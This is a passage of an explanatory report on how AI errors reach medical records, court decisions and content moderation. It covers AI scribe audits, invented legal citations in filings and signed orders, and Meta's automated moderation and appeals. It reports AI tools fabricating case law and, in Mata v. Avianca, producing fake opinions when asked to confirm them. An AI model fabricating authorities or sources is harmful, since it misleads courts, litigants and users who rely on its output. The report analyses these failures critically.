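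In the trial, experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts for bad advice. They judged 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate, and 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered only 284 of these decisions justified. Ignoring good advice was therefore probably a bigger problem in these clinics than following bad advice.

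### Injuries, near misses and errors found only in tests

Reports about AI in medicine often mix errors that harmed someone with errors that could have. For example, the OECD's incident monitor lists an audit of AI scribes in the Canadian province of Ontario under the heading *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026). The auditor general found inaccurate, incomplete and fabricated notes from most of the approved products, but the notes came from two simulated consultations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), so no patient was at risk from them. Such tests are useful because the correct content of the notes is known. All six products in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* left something out, which would have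 been hard to establish in a real clinic without a recording.

| What happened | Examples |
|---|---|
| Someone reported harm to a patient | A mild adverse event in the trial by Lukac and colleagues; distress over a wrong diagnosis in a story sent to Healthwatch |
| The error entered the record or reached the patient, with no injury reported | The London diabetes entry described by Nolan; the dropped "null" described by Stanciuc |
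| A clinician noticed it in the draft | The advice to continue chemotherapy in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* |
| The error occurred in a test | The simulated consultations in Ontario |

The second and third rows contain near misses, meaning serious errors that did not injure anyone. No case in the table involves a lasting physical injury. Scribes may still have caused such injuries without anyone making the connection, because an injury may occur months after the error, in another hospital where nobody knows that a model wrote the note.

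The Penda study shows how a health service can examine its incidents. Any employee could report harm or a near miss. For each report from the AI group, the investigators asked whether the tool's advice could have caused the harm, had failed to prevent it, or would have prevented it if the clinician had followed the advice. Recording only whether AI was involved would not have separated these cases. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the advice actively caused harm. iAfrica reported that two patients died during the study and that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts.

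A single well-investigated report can prove that a failure is possible and show which check failed, as the London case did. Reports are much less useful for estimating how often failures happen. Suppose AI scribes harm 1,000 patients a year, staff report 10% of the injuries, and investigators recognise the scribe's part in a fifth of those reports. The database would contain 20 cases linked to scribes. It would contain the same number if scribes harmed 200 patients, staff still reported 10% of the injuries, and investigators recognised the scribe's part in every report. A rise in reports can mean that the tools got worse, that more doctors use them, or that staff have learned what to look for.

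Somebody also has to classify the incident. The NHS representative called the London case human error, which in a database would group it with ordinary clerical mistakes. An omission may go unreported, since a doctor who treats an allergic reaction may conclude that the patient never mentioned the allergy.

Trials can compare similar groups of patients, but serious harm is rare. The Kenyan trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

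Incident reports also leave out the harm that a tool prevents. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri said that AI Consult had helped her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Without the tool, probably no one would have filed an incident report about the missed defect either, at least until the child became seriously ill.

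## How invented legal authorities get into court decisions

Lawyers in countries such as the United States and England support their arguments with authorities, mostly earlier court decisions. Judges have signed orders that cite invented precedents, even though these should be much easier to catch than a missing allergy in a medical note. A citation gives the parties' names and a reference number, so anyone with access to a legal database can look the decision up in about a minute.

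### From a research tool to a signed order

Invented precedents usually appear when someone asks an AI tool for decisions that support an argument. If none exist, the tool may make one up, and asking the same tool to confirm it doesn't help. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim against an airline, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the airline questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions.

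Colleagues on the same side often copy citations without looking them up. In a 2026 extradition appeal, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, cited two decisions that AI had invented. A junior barrister then reused both in a second document, and nobody noticed they were fake when a judge considered whether to let the appeal proceed, according to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026). The fake citations were discovered before the full hearing and didn't affect the result.

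The opposing side has the strongest reason to check the other side's citations, but it may have no lawyer, or one with too little time. Lawyers are also more used to arguing about what a decision means than about whether it exists.

In many American state courts, the judge asks the winning side's lawyer to draft the order. The lawyer can paste in the citations from the brief, so the judge sees the same precedent in two documents from the same lawyer. If the opponent hasn't objected, the judge has no warning of a problem. The office that accepts court filings doesn't check their legal content. Law clerks, who help judges with research, could check it, but many state trial judges have little or no such help.

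Once a judge signs an order that cites an invented precedent, the citation becomes part of an official court document. An appeal may not remove it, because appeal judges usually consider only the errors that a party raises in time. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, mentions a litigant who forfeited the claim that a court had relied on fictional cases.

If a brief cites 15 decisions, confirming that they exist takes about 15 minutes. Reading each for 20 minutes to see whether it supports the argument takes five hours. When a colleague, an opponent and a judge all miss an invented precedent, the most likely explanation is that none of them did even the 15-minute check.

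### Two signed orders in Georgia

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Nimat Shahid asked the trial court to reopen her divorce case, arguing that a published notice had not been a proper way to inform her of the proceedings. The court refused in an order that cited two nonexistent decisions. Her former husband's lawyer had cited the same two decisions in an earlier filing and had apparently drafted the order.

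Shahid found the problem and raised it on appeal. The lawyer's reply ignored the point, and 11 of its 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The lawyer cited one of the invented cases to support a request that Shahid pay the legal costs of the appeal, although Georgia law doesn't allow such an award. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* reproduces much of the decision.

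After Shahid appealed, the Court of Appeals cancelled the order and sent the case back for a new hearing. It also fined the lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allowed. The judges could only speculate that AI had written the brief, and they made no finding on who put the invented decisions into the order.

In the second case, Hannah Payne, who had been convicted of murder and sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years, asked for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI to write the briefs opposing her request and to draft the order denying it, and did not verify the citations. The trial court issued the order in September 2025.

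This time the justices of the Georgia Supreme Court raised the errors themselves, at oral argument in March 2026. They had identified nine citations in the order that did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for. The prosecutor first replied that she didn't believe the citations had been in her draft, and that the order had been revised. The justices pointed out that the same citations appeared in her briefs. In a written answer, the prosecutor admitted using AI, listed twelve more faulty citations from the trial court briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her appeal brief.

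In its opinion of 5 May 2026, reproduced in FindLaw's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the court suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months and required 12 extra hours of legal training. It also admonished the district attorney's office, over the objection of two justices. The trial court had to write a new order without using a draft from either side. Nearly eight months after the first order, Payne still had no ruling on the merits of her appeal, and the justices complained that dealing with the citations had taken significant time.

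On 10 June, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, the Georgia Court of Appeals found that another order drafted by a lawyer cited at least one invented decision, according to Berman. The order also misquoted real decisions and ignored binding Georgia precedent. The appeal judges called it "regrettable" that the trial court had caught none of this. The trial court had probably signed the order before the Payne decision, so the case is weak evidence of whether judges now check more carefully.

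### A corrected order that was still wrong

In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the errors arose in the judge's own office. Teachers, students and others had sued over a 2025 Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July 2025, federal judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked the law.

A judge's order in a Mississippi DEI case named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants nobody had sued in those roles. It quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law at issue. It also cited sworn statements from four people who do not appear in the record and may not exist, as Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*.

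The state's lawyers reported errors two days later. They could spot these mistakes without any research because they knew who the parties were and what the law contained. The court removed the order from the public record and replaced it with a corrected version dated 20 July. When the state asked the court to restore the original, the court refused and called the mistakes "clerical".

The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a federal appeals decision that doesn't exist. The court had evidently corrected the errors the state noticed without checking the whole document. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the *Cousins* citation the same month, but it remained in the order.

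Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write an early draft. Someone then mistakenly put the draft on the court's docket before the usual review by several lawyers, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. That may explain the first order, but it doesn't explain why the invented decision was still in the corrected one.

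The Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi, heard the state's appeal in 2026. One of its judges asked whether the panel could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed the ruling, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. On 22 October, the court lifted the longer-lasting injunction that had followed the July order and assigned the case to a new judge, but imposed no sanction. The majority based its decision partly on the fabrications and partly on its finding that Wingate had misread Supreme Court decisions.

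The plaintiffs lost their protection without a ruling on whether the law is constitutional. Mississippi can enforce the law while the case continues, and a school that repeatedly breaks it can lose state funding (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The state had to contest partly fictional orders for 15 months. It could prove what the first one contained only because its lawyers had filed a copy as an exhibit.

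The office of Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, had the same problem as Wingate's. An intern's research with ChatGPT put invented quotations into one of Neals's orders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025). Neals withdrew the order after litigants pointed out the errors.

### An invented precedent in a decision to prosecute

An invented authority can also influence an official decision before any court sees it. The English case *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin) concerned a 14-year-old boy accused of a serious offence when he was 11. In April 2026, a senior CPS prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution. Her written record of the decision cited *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 Court of Appeal ruling, three times. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later.

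The boy's lawyers asked the High Court to review the decision. They didn't see the written record until 7 October, less than two weeks before the hearing, and discovered that *R v J* does not exist, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal principles she had listed were not in that decision either and were wrong in law.

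The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference. The boy's barrister accepted that several of the principles were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others, as Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*. The prosecution could therefore continue. Because of the error, the boy's lawyers had to prepare a late extra argument within days, and it failed.

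The judgment doesn't mention AI or explain where the citation came from, so it doesn't prove that a generative model invented it. The only people outside the CPS with a reason to look up *R v J* didn't receive the record for more than five months, and that delay matters more than the citation's origin when assessing the checks.

The English judges asked whether the legal principles were correct without the invented precedent, while the Georgia Supreme Court cancelled Payne's order without deciding whether its result was right. The English approach avoids repeating a hearing that would end the same way. It works only if the judges can reconstruct the reasoning from sound authorities, which is harder when an order has dozens of faulty citations or invented facts may have influenced a discretionary decision. Cancelling the order is safer in such cases, but it can delay the case for a party who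 did nothing wrong.

### What 2,184 cases can and cannot measure

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, an average of five more a day. Most involve invented court rulings, but others involve false quotations, misrepresented rulings or fabricated evidence. In some cases, AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

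Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 come from the United States. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries involving people without lawyers and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026. Of the 587, 116 record a professional sanction. Among the entries involving lawyers that give a sum of money, the median is $3,000 and the highest is $110,204.

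None of these figures is an error rate. Calculating one would mean dividing the 2,184 by the number of filings lawyers prepared with AI, which nobody knows. A case enters the database only if somebody notices the fabrication, the court writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision. If a lawyer withdraws a brief or the parties settle, there may be no decision to record. As with reports of medical errors, the growth since 2023 may partly reflect better detection.

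The database also doesn't reliably show who makes the most mistakes. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. Small firms may make more errors because they have less time and support, but the figure may also reflect how many American lawyers work in small firms and that large firms may catch more errors before filing. She found no prosecutors among the American entries up to October 2025. The order in Payne's case had been issued by then, but nobody had yet exposed the problems with its citations.

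The pattern is similar in Britain, but on a smaller scale. When the barrister Matthew Lee began writing about invented citations in February 2025, he knew of two or three British cases. By October 2026 he had recorded 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). About 64% involved people without lawyers and 18% involved lawyers. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes errors more often.

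### How many judges use AI

Most of the entries concern people who file documents, but judges use the same tools. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey emailed to 502 randomly chosen US federal judges in December 2025, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common purpose was legal research, which 30% reported. Judges used tools built for lawyers more often than general chatbots.

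The low response rate makes the survey's estimate very uncertain. The published shares imply that 69 of the 112 judges who replied had used AI. If none of the 390 who didn't reply had used it, the true share among the 502 would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, but some who used it may have been reluctant to say so because the Senate inquiry into Wingate and Neals had become public weeks earlier.

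The errors in the two judges' orders came from a clerk and an intern, so rules for staff matter as much as the judge's own habits. In the survey, about a third of judges allowed their staff to use AI, 20.4% prohibited it and 24.1% had no official policy. Almost half said court administrators had not offered them AI training. The survey didn't ask how often AI tools had given wrong answers.

### Real decisions that don't support the argument

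Legal research tools that search real decisions should invent fewer precedents, but they can still misstate what a decision held. In the best-known test, published in 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if the cited source didn't support it, so these figures don't measure how often the tools invented decisions.

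Those figures are out of date, because the companies have since changed their products and the models behind them. The newer Colombian test by Manrique and colleagues is less direct evidence, since it used multiple-choice questions and models that could not search for sources. Products sold to lawyers still carry the risk. In *Farris*, an April 2026 appeal, a lawyer admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, and the court warned that errors remain possible even with tools from trusted providers, according to Vaquill. Only a repeat of the Stanford test on current products could show how much the rates have fallen.

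A misread decision is harder to catch than an invented one because it turns up when someone looks it up. None of the twelve extra citations that the prosecutor listed in Payne's case supported her arguments, but the justices noted only one as apparently nonexistent. Someone who checked only whether the decisions existed would have accepted most of them.

Deleting an invented citation may also leave the error in place. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers removed fake decisions from a filing but kept the statements of law those decisions were cited to support. The court refused to treat this as a correction and called it a coverup. Without the fake citation, the reader has less reason to question the statement.

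### Police reports, evidence and translation

AI errors can also affect the facts that a court considers. Some American police departments use software that drafts reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. The task resembles an AI scribe's, so the software might make similar errors, such as attributing a bystander's words to the suspect or leaving out that the suspect asked for a lawyer.

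An officer who signs such a draft may reread it months later to prepare for testimony, and then remember the software's version of events. The defence can compare the report with the recording if both survive. But most American convictions result from guilty pleas, so many defendants decide how to plead before anyone has tested the report in court. There is too little published evidence to say how often these drafts are wrong, or whether officers make fewer errors when they write their own.

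Summaries of evidence can fail in the same way as summaries of medical records. Wingate's clerk used Perplexity to compile information from the case file, and the resulting order cited statements from witnesses who weren't in the file. If the summary had left out a real witness, no one could have detected the omission from the order alone.

Errors can pass between sectors too. A clinical note describing a physical examination that never took place could become evidence in a negligence claim, where the doctor's lawyer would cite it as proof that the examination happened.

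Mistakes in machine-translated evidence are hard to catch because the speaker can't read the translation and the judge doesn't know what the speaker said. For example, software might turn "I did not sign it" into "I signed it". In an asylum claim, such a mistake may look like a contradiction between two interviews and make an honest applicant seem unreliable. A human interpreter can make the same mistake, but can also ask the speaker to repeat an unclear sentence.

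A British trial halted in 2026 after it emerged that the complainant had used AI-generated documents to prepare to give evidence, as So (2026) reports in *UK trial halts over witness' AI use*. Such documents could add details to a witness's memory that a jury would find hard to separate from what the witness actually saw.

### Help for people without lawyers

One argument for AI in courts is that it can help people who can't pay for a lawyer. Pfefferkorn points out that most Americans can't, which helps explain why they turn to free or cheap AI tools. A tenant facing eviction may learn from a chatbot which form to file and by what date. Without the chatbot, the tenant would often get no advice at all, and missing a deadline can lose a case just as citing an invented precedent can.

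The 885 American entries involving people without lawyers can't show whether AI helps or harms such people overall, because the database excludes useful, accurate filings. But AI errors can have severe consequences for them. In a 2023 case in Maine, a man without a lawyer cited two invented decisions, and the court dismissed his complaint and ordered him to pay legal costs. Checking the citations may have been harder for him than for a lawyer, because commercial legal databases are expensive.

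Some judges and law professors think courts should use AI more. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that supporters of the technology were dismayed when Neals responded to the errors in his order by banning AI from his office. Mr Justice Sweeting, who decided the English extradition appeal with the invented citations, wrote that growing use of AI in legal work "may be both necessary and beneficial". He blamed a lack of appropriate oversight. The Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT also gives some support to wider use of AI in courts.

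### Checking citations automatically

Software can catch invented precedents by extracting each citation and looking it up in a collection of real decisions. This doesn't rely on a language model's memory, so it avoids the main weakness of using one model to check another. Charlotin has built a reference checker, PelAIkan, which he demonstrates on filings from his database.

Software that looks up citations in a collection of decisions will raise false alarms because no collection is complete. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 citations, 1% are fake and the software flags all of them, but it also flags 2% of the genuine ones because those decisions are missing from its collection. It therefore flags 100 fakes and 198 real decisions, so only about a third of its warnings are correct. That precision would be dangerous if the software rejected filings by itself, but it is acceptable for prompting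 a lawyer to check, because the lawyer can usually settle the question by producing the decision from an official source. The source has to be official because a copy can also be fake, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, where the lawyers submitted purported copies of decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

To find misread decisions, the software must also compare the text of each decision with the brief's claim about it. This comparison requires a language model, which may misread the decision in the same way as the tool that drafted the brief. A court could still get most of the benefit with little effort by running the lookup on every proposed order before a judge signs it. The lookup would have flagged both invented decisions in Shahid's case. In Payne's, it would have flagged the nonexistent decisions but passed the real ones that the prosecutor had cited for the wrong point.

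## How automated moderation turns mistakes into mass removals

A platform's software can remove a post before anyone has reviewed it, whereas an invented precedent has to go unnoticed by a lawyer and a judge before it can affect a ruling. After a removal, the platform may automatically add a penalty to the user's record and close the account once there are enough penalties. It may also use software to answer the appeal. Because one classifier makes the first decision on every user's posts, a mistake about one kind of post affects everyone who writes such posts.

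### From a written rule to a removed post

Moderation starts with a written policy, such as a ban on threats of violence. For an older classifier, people label thousands of posts as violating or allowed, and the classifier learns to reproduce their labels. A language model can instead receive the policy in its prompt and interpret it each time it reviews a post. A platform can also train a language model on earlier moderation decisions. Meta uses its human reviewers' decisions this way, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

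Many of these systems produce a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a post is to break the rule, and the platform removes every post above a threshold. Suppose the score s is an accurate probability, a missed violation does harm M, and a wrongful removal does harm W. Leaving the post up then does an expected harm of s × M, and removing it does (1 − s) × W. Removal is the less harmful choice when

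s > W / (W + M)

If missing a death threat is as bad as deleting an innocent post, the threshold for deletion should be 0.5. If missing the threat is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 0.1, and the platform should delete a post that scores 0.2 even though it is probably innocent. The platform will therefore delete some innocent posts in order to catch threats. This calculation doesn't work if the scores are wrong for a particular kind of post.

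Suppose 100,000 people write "I'm going to kill him" about a friend who is late, and the policy on threats doesn't mention jokes. Human reviewers would interpret the rule differently and might remove 30,000 of the posts. A model that gives all of them a threat score of about 0.52 removes nearly all 100,000 at a threshold of 0.5 and hardly any at 0.55. A small change to the prompt could have the same effect as changing the threshold. The platform can also stop the mistake everywhere by correcting the prompt or threshold.

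### Slurs that mislead the software in both directions

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for themselves in their posts, with pride or affection. Software that checks only for the word will remove these posts and miss abuse that contains no slur.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community labelled each post, assuming its author belonged to the group. They judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses.

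The systems' agreement with the community's majority view ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Software that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems were right more often, both after the researchers had added definitions to the prompt. Nearly all the systems did worse than chance on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

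WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every post with reclaimed language as harmful. Its developers designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots, so it is unsuitable for moderating ordinary posts. ShieldGemma, a Google system, also flagged too many of these posts until the researchers added a sentence to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The change lowered its scores by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. This worked much like raising the threshold for flagging posts, because more innocent posts were left up but the risk of missing real abuse increased.

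The systems also differed a lot, and whether a system was built for moderation explained little of the difference. Whether a post using a reclaimed term stays up may therefore depend on which vendor the platform uses. This is less harmful to a user than the same mistake on every platform, but it is hard to defend as a way of applying rules. The test has limits, since its models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are no longer the strongest, and a platform may know more about an author than a single post reveals.

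Twitch, a live-streaming platform, lets streamers switch on a machine-learning chat filter called AutoMod. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent it more than 107,000 comments in channels that only they could see. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful comments overall and 6.8% of those in two collections of mostly implicit hate speech. It blocked all the messages that had previously got through once the researchers added slurs to them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless comments that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people.

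Changing the threshold cannot fix a filter like this, because catching more hate also means blocking more harmless comments. Twitch may stop more hate overall than the 22% suggests, since one of the collections consists of examples written to fool such filters, and Twitch seems to have blocked some messages with slurs before they reached AutoMod. Nothing in the audit suggests that AutoMod is a generative model. A language model should in principle use context better, and Chance and Chang offer some support for this, as Perspective API, an older scoring tool they included for comparison, was among the weakest performers.

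### How strikes close an account

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes how penalties add up at Meta, which created the Board to review its moderation decisions. A removal can add a strike to the user's record. The first strike usually brings only a warning, later ones bring restrictions, and each expires after a year. Meta closes the account at a set number of strikes, which differs for ordinary and severe violations. One egregious violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, is enough to close an account, so a single wrong classification in that category can lead to immediate closure.

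Closing accounts only after several strikes protects users when wrongful removals are scattered at random, but not when they fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose a million people who never break a rule each publish 300 posts a year, every wrongful removal brings a strike, and ten strikes close an account. If the software wrongly removes 0.5% of everyone's posts at random, about 4 people lose their accounts within a year. If it instead makes no mistakes with 90% of users but wrongly removes 5% of the posts of the other 10%, perhaps because of their dialect, the overall error rate is still 0.5%, but about 93,500 people lose their accounts.

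An appeal may not help users if the model deciding it misapplies the rule in the same way as the model that removed their posts.

### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

By May 2025, Meta was reporting that language models had begun to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WYSU (2025), an American radio station. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and would rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, one system stopped 5,000 attempted login thefts a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

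Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promised a gradual rollout. Meta would compare each system with the company's most experienced reviewers and use it only once it consistently did better than existing methods. But by June, language models had taken over about half of all review requests, and Meta aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (2026) attributes these figures to the Financial Times.

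Some employees warned that the change was too fast and had too little oversight. According to The Decoder, one insider said the models were still removing or hiding harmless posts, but didn't say how many. Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own new model, Muse Spark. Such a switch can change borderline decisions across the platform even if the written rules stay the same.

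Meta's main defence is that its systems "on average" make 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations, according to a statement quoted by Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. If that is right, keeping human reviewers for the same work would lead to more wrongful removals and more missed abuse.

The statement doesn't include the error rate that the 13% refers to. Suppose human reviewers correctly remove 900 posts and wrongly remove 100. With 10% more violations found and 13% fewer mistakes, the models would correctly remove 990 and wrongly remove 87. The share of removals that are correct would rise from 90% to about 92%, but about one removal in twelve would still be wrong. The statement also omits the share of violations that people find. If they find 60%, the models would find 66% and miss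 the other 34%.

A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors. If automation is cheap enough for Meta to review 15% more posts, a 13% lower error rate leaves the number of mistakes unchanged.

Mistakes could also become more common for some users even if the average error rate falls. Suppose error rates start out the same in all languages, then mistakes fall by 20% in the languages that account for 90% of decisions and rise by 50% in the rest. Total mistakes would fall by 0.9 × 20% − 0.1 × 50% = 13%. Meta said that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages, but these figures don't measure accuracy. According to Dupré, Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, but their accounts don't measure accuracy either. In a language for which Meta has hardly any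 reviewers, even a mediocre model may be better than what users had before.

Meta also didn't say in the statement who decided what counted as a mistake. A model trained on reviewers' decisions may repeat their misreadings, and a test scored against similar reviewers' decisions would count those misreadings as correct. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who chair the Oversight Board, welcomed the possible benefits and urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

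### Meta's count of its own mistakes

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Users produced hundreds of billions of posts and other content on the two platforms that quarter. Meta removed less than 1% of this content, and mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of all content.

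By the end of June 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). That is far better than in the earlier base-rate example, where five out of six removals were mistakes, but it still means that 80,000 to 90,000 of every million removals are wrongful, or about one in eleven or twelve. The error rate sounds much lower when measured against all posts, because fewer than one post in a thousand is removed by mistake.

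Language models may not have caused the rise on Instagram, although it coincided with their spread. A platform can also improve its precision by leaving doubtful posts alone. Meta changed its policies in January 2025 to allow more speech, and by the middle of that year its mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). That drop came well before language models handled half of the reviews.

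Meta tracks prevalence, its estimate of how common violating content is, to judge whether reducing wrongful removals led it to miss more abuse. Prevalence changed little in most categories in the first half of 2026. Adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to real-world events.

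These estimates depend on how a sample of posts is labelled. Meta attributed increases in several categories in 2025 largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence in the next reports. If these tools miss the same abuse as the tools that remove posts, that abuse will stay online and be left out of the statistics.

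The March report also mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025. Meta didn't say how many people it affected. Quarterly averages can hide such an episode almost completely, even though it harms users who lose a business page during it.

### Closed accounts and automated appeals

In late June 2026, the OECD's incident monitor still classed Meta's replacement of human moderators with AI as a hazard rather than an incident, because the news coverage described no harm (OECD, *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns*, 2026). A month later, the New York Times reported on users who had lost their accounts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes several of the cases.

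Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion for alleged fraud and deception. An automated appeal failed a week later, and Meta told her she couldn't request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until a newspaper intervened.

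Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had asked about, so these cases are not evidence that its new language models make bad decisions. They are better evidence of a problem with the appeals, which failed to correct the mistakes. In March, Meta had written that people would make the final decision on appeals against account closures. Hanson's experience is hard to reconcile with that, unless the promise applied only to appeals that get past an automated stage.

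More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals, but anyone can sign, so the total doesn't show how many bans were wrongful. Meta's precision figures don't show this either, because they cover removed content rather than closed accounts. According to McConnell in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Meta closes billions of accounts a year, many of them for good reason. If it closed one billion and one closure in a thousand was wrong, a million users would lose their accounts by mistake.

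### The Oversight Board's first decision on a closed account

McConnell is a member of the Oversight Board, which previously could review decisions about posts but not whole accounts. Meta asked it to review one account closure as a pilot, and the Board published its decision on 4 June 2026. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it.

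The Board agreed with Meta's decision to close the account permanently, but it was seriously concerned that the threats had stayed up for so long. Meta had not reviewed either threat promptly. It found them only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and even then only on the second internal review. Someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. In this case, a missed violation exposed a person to danger for a long time, which is at least as serious as a wrongful ban.

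Meta had also given the account holder poor warning that it might close the account. It doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The only penalty short of closure is a ban on live broadcasts, which Meta had imposed on this user ten times. The Board doubted that such a ban discourages people from posting threats, especially since many users never broadcast live. It suggested temporarily blocking the user from posting.

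Meta's explanations of its rules contradicted each other. One page said five strikes could lead to a 30-day ban on creating content, and another said ten. The Board also found it hard to follow the difference between "egregious" violations, which can close an account at once, and "severe" ones, which count as strikes. It wanted a more detailed framework for reviewers, because vague criteria could lead them to different outcomes. A model would probably apply such criteria more evenly, but it might apply the same wrong interpretation to everyone.

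More than 750 people and organisations sent comments. Many wrote that Meta had accused them of posting child exploitation material when they had never posted any, or that software seemed to have decided their appeals. The Board couldn't use these comments to estimate an error rate, since people who had lost accounts had the most reason to write. It asked platforms to tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played, let them explain their side in writing, and prioritise human review in borderline cases. It also asked for detailed statistics on account closures. Because this was a pilot, these are principles for the industry and not formal recommendations to Meta.

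### A security system suspends a protest group

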